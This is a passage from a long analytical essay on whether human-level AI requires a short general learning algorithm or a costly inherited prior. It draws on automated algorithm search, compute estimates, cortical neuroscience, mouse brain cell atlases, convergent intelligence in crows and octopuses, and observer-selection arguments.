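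Byrnes has a good explanation for this pattern, which is that automated search works best for programs that run quickly and are too complicated for a person to write. One example is a program that recognises trucks in photographs, which can label thousands of pictures a second but needs a huge amount of detail about what trucks look like. Learning algorithms are the opposite, since testing one properly can take weeks on a large cluster, and Byrnes thinks the good ones rest on a few simple principles.

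Byrnes accepts that machines will tune the settings of an algorithm that people designed, or choose how many layers a network has, but he doubts that they will work out the basic method. When he wrote the essay, he knew of no attempt to search for a whole learning algorithm that had beaten the best human designs. He discusses GPT-3, an early LLM, as a possible exception, because it could pick up patterns from the text in its prompt without being programmed to. He doesn't count it because he doesn't think that kind of learning is enough for AGI.

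### What automated searches have found

Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, made an early attempt to evolve learning programs almost from scratch. Their evolutionary search built programs out of basic mathematical operations. Each program had three parts, which set up its memory, made predictions and learned from the results, and all three started out empty. The researchers used tiny image-recognition tasks, so a single processor core could test thousands of programs a second.

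The search rediscovered two-layer neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method for training them, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. It then found several newer techniques, such as averaging a network's weights over time. Good programs were extremely rare, in some cases about one in 10¹², which is roughly the chance of guessing 40 bits correctly. A thousand cores, each testing 5,000 programs a second, would need more than two days to test 10¹² programs. The evolutionary search did much better than random guessing on the harder tasks because it could build on programs that were only partly right. The best program's score rose in steps, and each step came from an identifiable idea that researchers already knew.

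The search in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) started instead from a good method, AdamW, which is a widely used rule for adjusting a network's weights during training. The search modified AdamW and tested the variants on small tasks. The researchers then simplified the result by hand into a new rule called Lion, which is only a few lines long. In the best case, Lion cut the computation needed to train an image model to a given standard by a factor of five. People had missed this very short design, though it was a small change to something they had already invented.

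The strongest counterexample to Byrnes is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards. *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that taught many others. This teacher network used each game-playing program's past behavior to produce targets for it to learn from. When the targets improved play, the researchers' system adjusted the teacher to produce more like them. The programs also made predictions whose meaning nobody had specified, so the teacher could determine what was useful to predict.

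The researchers trained one version of the teacher on 57 Atari games, using about a thousand of Google's TPU cores for less than three days. At the chips' rated speed, that is at most about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, or roughly 1/30,000 of Grok 4's training run. The rule it learned beat the best human-designed rules on Atari and worked well on games it hadn't seen. A version trained on a wider range of games did better on unfamiliar ones. The search progressed through a huge number of small adjustments. In 2020, some of the same researchers had published a weaker predecessor, which learned its rule in toy worlds and could play Atari games, but not as well as the leading methods.

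Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) searches through ordinary computer code. An LLM suggests changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions go back to the LLM for more changes. DeepMind reports that a few thousand suggestions can be enough, whereas an earlier system needed millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply certain 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications instead of 49. It also made one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. Closing a 500-fold gap in computation would take about 600 successive 1% reductions. None of these results was a new general learning algorithm.

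### Does this refute Byrnes?

One part of his argument is now out of date, because an automated search has produced a learning rule that beat the best human-designed ones on a well-known test. The rule is a neural network rather than a handful of settings, and its creators had to run experiments to understand what its predictions were for.

But people still supplied most of the design. Oh and colleagues chose the neural networks, used backpropagation to train them, and decided that the teacher should set targets. Chen and colleagues started from AdamW. Only AutoML-Zero began with almost no learning method, and it got no further than ideas researchers had known for years. So the record supports a weaker version of Byrnes's claim, in which people invent the general method and machines increasingly fill in parts that people used to design by hand.

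These searches are also a biased sample for judging how suddenly a breakthrough might come. Each relied on scores for partial success, so it could find only designs reachable through a series of improvements. Their steady progress doesn't rule out a better algorithm whose score doesn't improve until most of it is in place. This kind of search would probably miss such an algorithm, though a person with a theory might find it.

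### The price of each test

A pass-or-fail test gives at most one bit of information. If a search had to find all 10 million bits specifying a brain in Worden's example, it would need at least 10 million such tests. Training each candidate for a human lifetime takes 10²⁴ FLOP by Carlsmith's central estimate, so the search would use at least 10³¹ FLOP. That is ten billion times less than the evolution anchor, but 20,000 times as much as Grok 4's training run.

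Much of that search could be unnecessary. Detailed scores give more information than a pass or fail, people can write large parts of the design, and a machine doesn't need instincts for running a body. If short tests of 10²⁰ FLOP each were good enough, 10 million of them would take 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training run. A search over 10,000 bits, with people supplying the rest, would take a thousandth as much compute.

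Short tests may not be enough to identify the best candidates. Atari games give a score within minutes, and AlphaEvolve can time a piece of code almost immediately. But the knowledge-building that Byrnes thinks LLMs lack takes months or years. A candidate that is good at it might look no better than the others after an hour, and developers would have to train it for much longer to see the difference.

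## Is what the brain inherits general or specific?

A herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. The chick doesn't have to learn this, but the knowledge won't help it with anything else. If human learning depends on thousands of inherited details this narrow, engineers will have to find each of them or a substitute. Other assumptions, such as "patterns tend to recur" or "things are made of parts", help with almost everything. If a short list of these explains why people need so little data, researchers might be able to write it down by thinking hard about learning, without repeating much of evolution's search.

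### Why can anyone learn rocket engineering?

Byrnes argues that whatever lets people learn rocket engineering must be general, and therefore fairly simple, because our ancestors didn't build rockets. One could object that making tools, tracking animals and learning about plants were similar enough for natural selection to have prepared us. Byrnes considers this compatible with his argument, because what those activities share with rocket engineering is very abstract. For example, in all of them the parts of a pattern are usually close together in space and time.

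He isn't claiming that the whole brain is simple. Something in it specifies exactly which muscles to contract when a person vomits, for example, and engineers can leave that out. He doesn't expect anyone to fully understand the brain's algorithm until after superintelligence arrives.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar argument in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks evolution probably helped us a lot with vision, hearing and movement, since our ancestors needed these for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these hardly existed until recently. Sutskever takes this as a sign that people may just have "better machine learning, period". He accepts that AI models already outperform the average person at mathematics and programming, but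 claims that people are better at learning them.

One of Sutskever's own examples shows a weakness in the argument. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his time at home and had seen little variety. He suggests that evolution may explain this too. But our ancestors were not selected for recognising cars, so if evolution does explain it, abilities that evolved for older purposes can work very well on new objects. The same could be true of engineering, because a rocket engineer imagines shapes in space, guesses at causes and works out what colleagues mean, and evolution had a long time to tune the brain for all of these.

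Rocket engineering is also a biased sample of the things a mind might learn, because people built it out of ideas they could grasp. Most of us can recognise hundreds of faces but would struggle to memorise 200 random letters, which is trivial for a computer. So human skills look more general to us than they would to someone who could see everything we are bad at.

In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader objected that people need years of help from adults, and that he knew of no brilliant people who had grown up without it. Byrnes replied that some young people teach themselves a subject to expert level from a library or the internet. A library is full of explanations written for people, but LLMs train on many of the same books, so good explanations can't be the whole reason people need less data than LLMs do.

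Sutskever's example of learning to drive allows for a mixture of the two accounts. A teenager gets no external score but can tell immediately how badly the drive is going, and becomes competent after about ten hours. Sutskever attributes this to the brain's value function, its running sense of how well things are going, which he says is remarkably robust in people. If that sense depends on inherited drives, learning a completely new skill may still rely on details that evolution took a long time to get right.

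### A general prior can still be complicated

The assumption that patterns tend to recur is short to state in English, but a learner also needs to know how much evidence to require. A child should learn from a single burn not to touch a hot stove, but shouldn't give up apples after biting into one rotten one. The learner also has to decide how quickly to forget, how far to generalise, and what to do when two patterns conflict.

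Suppose a general learner has 20 such settings, each with 1,024 possible values. The whole list takes up only 25 bytes, but as with the encryption key, the difficulty of finding it depends on how many details have to be right together. Engineers need at most 20,480 tests if they can tune each setting separately, but up to about 10⁶⁰ if only the right combination works. So even a completely general prior can be very hard to find.

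General assumptions should help on many kinds of task, which is a big advantage for engineers. A researcher can test one on whichever tasks take the least compute, and an improvement on ten unrelated tasks is unlikely to be a fluke. A detail like the gull's red spot helps only in the situation it evolved for, so the researcher has to simulate that situation to find it. But this advantage disappears if the assumption matters only for learning that takes months.

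The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought there was no general trick behind intelligence. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen quotes him as saying that "the power of intelligence stems from our vast diversity". Minsky pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions, many with different structures and functions. Nielsen isn't convinced, because one principle can produce very different results, as gravity does with the paths of planets and comets. He expects AI to need many simple ideas, each of which would be general.

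*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, supports Byrnes's view and treats nearly all mental skills as learned. But its list of what is innate includes a rough overall layout, a small library of simple circuits, and the machinery for learning and reward, which it calls "somewhat complicated".

### One sheet of cortex

Byrnes relies most on the idea of a uniform cortex, which goes back to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1978 proposal that every part of the cortex works on a common principle. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, describe his picture of the cortex as a sheet of closely packed columns. Each large column has about 60,000 cells arranged in layers, and most of its connections reach no further than a couple of millimetres. If all the columns run the same algorithm,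 the areas for seeing, hearing and planning differ mainly in the signals they receive.

A uniform cortex needs a shorter description than a varied one, because the genome can encode one column and then repeat it. The human primary visual area has about 200 million neurons, but it may need no more instructions than a much smaller area. The description of one column could still be long, just as a warehouse can be full of identical laptops that are each complex.

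The cortex also isn't perfectly uniform. Since the early twentieth century, anatomists have divided it into areas by the kinds of cells they contain and how densely the cells are packed. A few areas involved in judgement and decision-making have large "spindle cells" that most others lack. Dean and colleagues think that reasoning about sequences and hierarchies of tasks, which depends on the front of the brain, seems to need more sophisticated inference than the algorithms proposed for the senses can provide. They allow that the sensory areas might be capable of such inference too, and that nobody has noticed.

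The areas are in nearly the same places in every person. Each could have its own inherited program, but a general learner would also produce a similar map, because nerve fibres from the eyes arrive in the same place in every person. Some blind people who find their way by listening to echoes process those echoes partly in what is normally visual cortex.

### The rewired ferrets

Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this directly by sending signals from the eyes to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The researchers operated on ferrets one day after birth, cutting off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus. When the ferrets were adults, the researchers showed them striped patterns and recorded how the auditory cortex responded (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur,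 2000, *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*).

In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds most strongly to lines at a particular angle, and cells that respond to the same angle sit together. The rewired auditory cortex developed both features. Its cells were as selective as those in visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly. "Pinwheels", the points where regions responding to different angles meet, numbered 4.5 per square millimetre in visual cortex and 1.1 in rewired cortex. The wiring within the cortex changed too. A small area of rewired cortex was connected to about 12 separate patches of cells around it, the same number as in visual cortex, compared with four in normal auditory cortex. The patches were larger and less regular than in visual cortex.

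So the signals a sensory area receives can determine much, but not all, of its structure. Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization" than visual cortex.

The group also tested whether the animals could see with this cortex. They trained ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights that only the rewired pathway could detect. The ferrets responded as they would to a light, and lost the ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired cortex. The ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, but their vision was less sharp than normal. *Against cortical reorganisation*, a sceptical review, points out that detecting a light doesn't require cells that prefer particular angles. The auditory cortex may have been doing the same general signal detection as always, with a new input. Telling stripes apart takes more than that,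 but much less than recognising a face does.

The poor vision is hard to interpret because the rewired cortex gets most of its signals from a different class of retinal cell than visual cortex does. Even a perfectly general learner might see badly with that input. The surgery could also have caused damage unrelated to how general the cortex is.

The cells' preference for lines is also easy to overinterpret. Dean and colleagues describe work in which several different learning algorithms produced similar features from sensory data, and none was obviously the best. The LessWrong essay treats this as support for a single cortical algorithm. I think it makes the ferret result less informative, because the result fits many algorithms, including ones that could never learn engineering. The experiment also compared two sensory areas, so it doesn't show whether the areas people use for planning work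 the same way.

### Born ready

A foal that walks within hours of birth has inherited something specific. But circuits in the spinal cord and brainstem produce much of the rhythm of walking, so the foal's skill is compatible with a general cortex. Newly hatched chicks are harder to explain this way because they recognise objects after very little visual experience, though determining how much of this ability they inherit requires a careful comparison with vision models.

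Human babies can do much less at birth, but some abilities that appear later may be inherited rather than learned. They may emerge only as the brain matures, just as beards grow only after puberty begins.

The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke has long argued that infants start with a few basic expectations about objects, for example that they hold together and move as wholes. In 1983 she and Philip Kellman showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Once the babies lost interest, they saw either a complete rod or two short pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the pieces, as if they had expected one rod.

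In 1990, Alan Slater and colleagues repeated the experiment with newborns, who looked longer at the complete rod instead. In later studies, two-month-olds responded like the older babies when the block was narrower. The expectation may therefore be learned, or newborns may have it but see too poorly to use it. At eight waking hours a day, a four-month-old has had nearly a thousand hours of looking at the world, which is plenty of time to learn that things moving together are usually connected.

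Results of this kind also depend on small differences in looking or reaching, and some have not held up. A 2007 experiment found that infants preferred a character that helped another up a hill to one that got in its way. When dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for the ManyBabies project, published in 2024, infants chose the helper only about half the time. The experiment was about social judgement, so the failed replication doesn't refute Spelke, but it is a reason to be careful with claims about what babies know.

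Even if Spelke is right, expectations about objects fall between a red spot and "patterns tend to recur" in generality. They apply to stones, cups and rocket parts, but not to prime numbers. If there are only a few, engineers could add them by hand or let a machine learn them from video.

### Counting cell types

If evolution put most of its specific detail outside the cortex, the older parts of the brain might contain more kinds of cells. Two groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain in 2023 that can be used to check this. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, measured which genes were active in about four million cells and sorted the cells into 5,322 clusters, nearly all of which were neuronal.

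| Neurons in the mouse brain | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus and smell areas, excitatory | 517 |
| Cortex, striatum and nearby areas, inhibitory | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and extended amygdala | 1,404 |
| Midbrain and hindbrain, mostly excitatory | 1,431 |
| Midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, inhibitory | 1,040 |

Some clusters belong to more than one row, and the second row mixes cortical cells with others, so the table doesn't give a total for the cortex. Still, the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have the most clusters, even though the cortex and closely related structures take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major part of the brain.

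Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023), in *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, used a different method and found 4,998 clusters. Diversity was greatest in the midbrain, followed by the hypothalamus and two parts of the hindbrain. *Cluster replicability in single-cell and single-nucleus atlases of the mouse brain* compared the two atlases and found that their cluster counts for each region correlated at 0.91, even though the groups had sampled the regions differently. The choice of where to take cells therefore probably doesn't explain the pattern.

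The count of cell clusters fits the idea of a fairly uniform learner surrounded by older regions full of special-purpose parts, but it depends on how different two cells must be to belong to separate clusters. Yao and colleagues found that clusters in the hypothalamus and brainstem tend to be more alike than those in the cortex. A single cortical area also contains more clusters than many small structures in those older regions.

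We also can't convert a count of clusters directly into a description length. Langlieb and colleagues could usually identify a cluster by a combination of three genes. Choosing three genes from the 8,460 that Yao and colleagues used to tell clusters apart takes at most 39 bits, so labels for 5,000 clusters would fit in about 24 KB. A table of connection probabilities, which came to 9 MB for 3,000 types of neuron, would grow to 25 MB for 5,000, though most of its entries would probably be zero because most clusters are confined to small regions. The specific detail could take anywhere from about 24 KB to 25 MB, or more if each type also has its own learning rule.

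Many of these cells are also irrelevant to building AGI. The hypothalamus helps control thirst, body temperature and mating, and some of the clusters there contain mostly cells from one sex. A few of the other cells may matter a great deal if they help make a child curious or eager to copy other people, because a child without those drives would learn much less with the same cortex. Nobody can yet identify those cells from a list of active genes.

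## What does the separate evolution of intelligence in birds, octopuses and mammals show?

Mice and people inherited most of their traits from the same ancestors, so studying mice can't easily show which inherited traits a flexible learner needs. Birds and octopuses are a better comparison because their intelligence evolved separately from that of mammals. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve similar abilities or structures, as birds and bats did with wings. Crows have no six-layered cortex, and octopuses have most of their neurons in their arms, yet both can solve problems that don't come up in the wild.

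Some people take the separate evolution of intelligence in birds, octopuses and mammals as a sign that intelligence isn't very hard to build. They reason that if several kinds of brain became clever independently, many designs must work, and a clever learner can't need a very specific prior. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the roboticist Hans Moravec was already relying on cases like these in 1976. The argument favours the compact-algorithm account, since anything shared by crows, octopuses and apes is likely to be general.

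The lineages leading to birds and mammals separated about 320 million years ago. Their last common ancestor probably looked a bit like a lizard and already had a forebrain. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses are therefore a more independent case of intelligence evolving than birds are, but scientists know much more about birds.

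### Crows, jays and cockatoos

*Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* lists tool-making, planning, causal reasoning and mirror self-recognition among the abilities reported in the crow family. In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, though nobody had taught her to bend wire. But in 2016 researchers reported that wild-caught crows of her species also bend their twig tools, and hand-raised ones start using sticks without ever seeing another crow do it. So Betty may have inherited much of her skill. Rooks are better evidence of flexibility, because captive ones have also made wire hooks even though rooks don't use tools in the wild.

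Experiments are more convincing when researchers change the problem after the animal has solved it. In 2009, Alex Taylor and colleagues gave six New Caledonian crows a tube from which they had to pull food without dropping it into a trap. Three learned to do this after many attempts. The researchers then removed visual cues the birds might have relied on, and later replaced the tube with a table that had a hole in it and looked quite different. The three crows still avoided the trap, which they couldn't have done by memorising what the tube looked like.

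In a 2013 experiment, Goffin's cockatoos faced a box with five different locks, each blocking the next. One bird opened it without help in under two hours, and others succeeded after some help. When the researchers removed, disabled or rearranged locks, the birds tended to go to the ones that still had to be opened instead of repeating the old sequence.

Western scrub-jays seem to plan. In 2007, researchers kept them on some mornings in a room where they got breakfast and on others in a room where they didn't. When the birds unexpectedly got nuts to store one evening, they stored more in the room without breakfast. They had never been able to store food there before, so this wasn't a habit. But scrub-jays hide food all the time, and they may have inherited an ability to plan meals that doesn't extend to anything else.

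*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens did about as well as chimpanzees and orangutans on tests adapted from ones for apes, except on spatial tasks. It tested only eight birds, all raised by people. Small samples are normal in this field, and some results have failed to replicate. In 2008, two of five magpies appeared to recognise themselves in a mirror, but researchers who repeated the experiment in 2020 found no sign of it.

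The tests with changed problems show that some birds can apply what they have learned to an unfamiliar situation. These tests are less informative about sample efficiency, because few compare how much experience different species need to learn the same thing.

### More neurons in less space

Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in more than two dozen bird species for *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016). They dissolved pieces of brain into an even suspension and counted the cell nuclei in a small sample. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. A macaw's brain is the size of an unshelled walnut and a macaque's is the size of a lemon, but the macaw has more neurons in its forebrain, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to the term ‘bird brain’*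 (2016).

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, extended the count to 251 species of birds, mammals and reptiles. Birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same weight. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, while a 4.5-gram goldcrest has 164 million. The researchers found only four major upward shifts in more than 300 million years. These came with the first mammals, the first birds, the monkeys and apes, and a group of land birds that includes parrots, owls and songbirds.

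Kverková and colleagues suggest that warm blood made the first increases in neuron numbers sustainable. Neurons use energy even at rest, but if an animal already burns a lot to keep warm, extra neurons raise its total energy use by a smaller percentage. The naked mole-rat, a mammal with a very slow metabolism, packs the neurons in its forebrain about as loosely as a reptile.

The human brain also differs from those of other apes mainly in its number of neurons. Lancaster (2024), in *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, reports that people have about twice as many cortical neurons as other great apes, arranged in the same layers. Researchers have not yet confirmed any type of neuron unique to humans. These findings agree with Worden's conclusion that evolution added very little new design to the human brain, but counting neurons doesn't show how complex the older design is.

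### Did the same circuit evolve twice?

Anatomists long saw the bird forebrain as a set of clumps without layers or columns. In 2020, Martin Stacho and colleagues used polarised light to map the direction of nerve fibres in the brains of pigeons and barn owls, and injected tracers to follow individual connections. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* describes their finding that the sensory areas contain columns of small circuits, repeated side by side much as in mammalian cortex. The circuits were very similar in two separate visual pathways.

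This pattern stops at the sensory areas, so it gives only limited support to the idea of a universal cortical algorithm. *The conscious crow* discusses an area that does much the same job in crows as the prefrontal cortex does in people, and that area lacks the columns. So the parts of a brain that plan don't have to be arranged as a uniform sheet of columns. Bird and mammal brains look more alike on a larger scale. Both consist of specialised modules connected through a few busy hubs, according to *Dopamine modulation of learning and memory in the prefrontal cortex*.

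Harvey Karten noticed in the 1960s that sensory signals pass through similar circuits in birds and mammals. As *Functional constraints in the evolution of brain circuits* explains, he concluded that both groups had inherited the circuit from their common ancestor. If he was right, the circuit evolved once, so we shouldn't count it as two successes.

Three papers in *Science* tested this in February 2025. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied how sensory circuits grow in chicks, geckos and mice. In each circuit, some neurons receive signals from the senses, some combine them and some send the result out. The researchers injected chick embryos with a chemical that labels newly formed cells, then checked where those cells ended up. In one of the two chick circuits they studied, the first neurons to form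 become the receivers, and the last don't join the circuit. In mice, other neurons form before the receivers, and the last to form combine the signals. The chick and mouse circuits also grow from different parts of the embryonic forebrain.

The team then measured which genes were active in individual cells. Inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, were similar in chicks and mice, but the excitatory neurons that make up the three stations mostly weren't. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues concluded that the circuits had evolved separately. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the team, compared them to the wings of birds and bats.

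Their conclusion assumes that circuits inherited from a common ancestor would still develop in the same way. Some biologists instead treat cells with the same gene activity as related, wherever they grow. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* compared cell types in chickens, mice and reptiles, and also found that most inhibitory neurons are shared. Excitatory neurons had stayed similar in and around the hippocampus but not elsewhere. Two bird brain regions that start in different parts of the embryo ended up with similar gene activity. Similar gene activity therefore doesn't necessarily mean shared ancestry, and where a neuron forms doesn't determine all of its features.

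The third paper, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, used neural networks to compare enhancers, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on in particular cells. One group of excitatory neurons in birds closely resembled those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex. Researchers still disagree about ancestry, and the 2026 paper *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* treats how forebrain regions match across species as an open question.

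These papers cover where neurons come from and which genes they use. They don't cover how the connections between neurons change when an animal learns, which matters more to the dispute about AGI than how the circuits are wired. Birds and mammals could have evolved separate circuits that both use a learning rule inherited from their common ancestor.

### Octopuses and cuttlefish

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, which Lancaster notes is the most of any invertebrate and almost ten times as many as a mouse has. Roughly two thirds are in the arms, which can do a lot without the brain. The brain is a ring of lobes around the gullet.

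Octopuses explore new objects and remember things for a long time. Some carry coconut shells across the sea floor and later hide inside them. That looks like planning, but the field observations reported in 2009 don't show how much of the behavior is learned. A well-known 1992 experiment suggested that octopuses can learn which of two balls to attack by watching another octopus, but it has had little independent confirmation.

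A 2021 experiment on cuttlefish had better controls. Six animals could eat a piece of prawn immediately or wait for live shrimp, which they preferred. They waited, some for more than two minutes. When they could see the shrimp but couldn't get it, they took the prawn instead, so the sight of their favourite food doesn't explain the waiting. However, cuttlefish spend much of their lives keeping still to avoid predators, which may have given them patience without much general intelligence.

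Few laboratories keep cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, and hardly any have tested whether these animals, like Taylor's crows, can transfer a solution to a problem that looks different. There is therefore much less evidence of flexible problem-solving in cephalopods than in birds. But octopuses are useful subjects because they live alone, usually for only a year or two, and never meet their parents, so an octopus has to rely on what it inherits and what it can learn for itself.

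The first octopus genome, published in 2015, contained 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that help nerve cells recognise each other. That is more than twice as many as mammals have, and mammals acquired most of theirs separately. Both lineages may have needed large sets of molecular labels to wire a big brain. If so, these sets had to evolve twice, but engineers can skip them because a programmer can give each artificial neuron a number.

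The vertical lobe, which octopuses use for learning, has a simple layout. About 1.8 million neurons send signals to 25 million tiny cells, which pass them on to only 65,000 large ones. Spreading signals over many cells helps distinguish similar experiences, and the large cells can then connect each experience with a response. When biologists removed the lobe in the 1950s, octopuses could still see and hunt but had trouble learning new tasks. Insects have a similar circuit in a brain region called the mushroom body, and the mammalian cerebellum also spreads signals over a huge number of small cells.

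Cuttlefish have a vertical lobe with much the same layout as that of octopuses, but the connections that change most easily lead out of the tiny cells rather than into them. The overall layout seems to have persisted as the two groups evolved, while the site of learning changed, so a circuit can work well without matching a relative's in every detail.

### Many designs can all be expensive

Even if several designs for intelligence work, each could still be complex. Airbus and Boeing airliners have different designs, but each needs millions of parts. Similarly, a crow might rely on many inherited details, and an octopus on many different ones.

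Having many possible designs doesn't make a blind search much easier either. Suppose a learner takes 10 million bits to specify, as in Worden's example. If a million different designs work, a blind search is a million times more likely to find one. But a million is only about 2²⁰, so this saves about 20 bits, and the search still has to get the equivalent of about 9,999,980 bits right.

Convergence shows that evolution can't have relied on blind luck. If separate lineages improved from simple nervous systems to something like a crow's or an octopus's, the intermediate steps were probably useful. This supports the costly-prior account's claim that a long search produces partial results. It doesn't rule out the compact-algorithm account, because a short algorithm may also have useful early versions.

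Evolution may also have done the hard part before these lineages split. Birds and mammals inherited a forebrain from their common ancestor, along with dopamine, a chemical that helps animals learn from rewards. The ancestor we share with octopuses already had neurons that communicated through chemicals, and octopuses still use many of the same ones we do. If that ancestor also passed on a good learning rule, the intelligence of crows, octopuses and people builds on a rule that evolved only once.

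Engineers may already have reproduced some of this shared part, since they have artificial neurons and programs that learn from reward. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a model of a neuron can predict the neuron's behaviour well and still leave out something subtle that matters. They also worry that nervous systems evolved only once, in which case we couldn't tell how lucky that was. There is less reason to worry if, as Lancaster reports, comb jellies probably evolved a nervous system of their own, with a continuous net instead of separate neurons. But no comb jelly became clever, so they don't show that a second kind of nervous system could have led to intelligence.

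If evolution repeatedly produced the same circuit, the range of designs that work may be narrow. Eyes show that a narrow range can still be easy to find. Octopus and human eyes both focus light through a lens onto a sheet of light-sensitive cells. Most arrangements of these parts would give a useless blur, but evolution found a good one more than once because every small improvement in vision helped. Both lineages had a head start, since their common ancestor already had the light-sensitive proteins and a gene that helps eyes form.

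If only a few designs can produce intelligence, engineers can't use just any design, but one that works might have a short description. The plan of the octopus's vertical lobe, for example, takes only a few sentences to describe, though its settings could still be hard to find.

### The observer selection effect

Our own existence may not be evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because anyone who considers the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this observer selection effect with two possibilities. In one, most planets with life eventually produce intelligence like ours, while in the other, only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ does. In either case, observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet. If this effect has misled us, estimates of evolution's computation that count only Earth could be far too low, because the full search would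 include all the planets where intelligence failed to evolve.

How to reason about this is controversial. Suppose someone tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1% are, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also favour possibilities in which more people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number. Seeing the number cancels that effect, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

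Under SIA, the selection effect hardly matters. Easy evolution would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, enough to overwhelm almost any evidence on the other side. But SIA also requires anyone who thinks there is some chance of infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it, which many people find too much to accept. Under SSA, our existence fits easy and hard evolution equally well, so we need other evidence.

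Shulman and Bostrom look for evidence of how hard intelligence is to evolve in animals that aren't our ancestors. They use echolocating bats, which humans could exist without, to illustrate the reasoning. If you start out thinking it equally likely that such animals appear on 1% or 100% of planets like ours, finding them here makes 100% a hundred times more likely than 1%. Octopuses and crows weren't necessary for our existence either, so their intelligence is evidence that evolving that level of intelligence from a simple nervous system isn't extremely hard.

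The argument has limits. A crow's methods might not scale up to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't learn chemistry by running on a bigger computer. The lineages may also have shared some luck. For example, the extinction of most dinosaurs may have given both mammals and the surviving birds their chance, in which case their later successes weren't fully independent. A set of slides by Shulman also allows that the common ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to extend, and that we may be here only because of that.

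### From crows to people

No bird or cephalopod has evolved the ability to learn mathematics or engineering. Human-level intelligence might be easy to evolve from a crow's brain, and humans may have evolved it first. Humans then spread across the world and drove many other species to extinction, perhaps including their closest relatives, so a second species would have had little opportunity. Or the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's might be extremely hard. Convergent evolution doesn't show which is true, because only one species has reached human-level intelligence, and we had to belong to such a species to ask the question.

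The timing of evolution gives some further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use a model developed by the physicist Brandon Carter and by Robin Hanson, in which a "hard step" is one that would take longer on average than the whole period in which Earth can support life. Hanson compares evolution to someone with an hour to pick several locks by trial and error. We hear only from the people who open every lock in time, and their successes tend to be spread over the hour, however hard the locks were. If there were many hard locks, they would usually open the last one just before the hour ended.

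Earth may have about 1.1 billion of its 5.5 billion habitable years left, so roughly 80% of the time has passed. With *n* hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish this early is 0.8ⁿ.

| Hard steps | Successful planets that finish as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 51% |
| 7 | 21% |
| 20 | 1% |

Hundreds of hard steps are therefore very unlikely. We also shouldn't expect several close together. If there were seven and the last made us human, the other six could have come at any time in the previous 4.4 billion years, so the chance that one of them also fell in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. Shulman and Bostrom likewise infer that there was at most one hard step in that period. But the model can miss some kinds of luck. If the first nervous system to evolve shut out all later ones, most planets might get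 stuck with a kind that can't be extended, and the timing on the lucky planets would still look normal.

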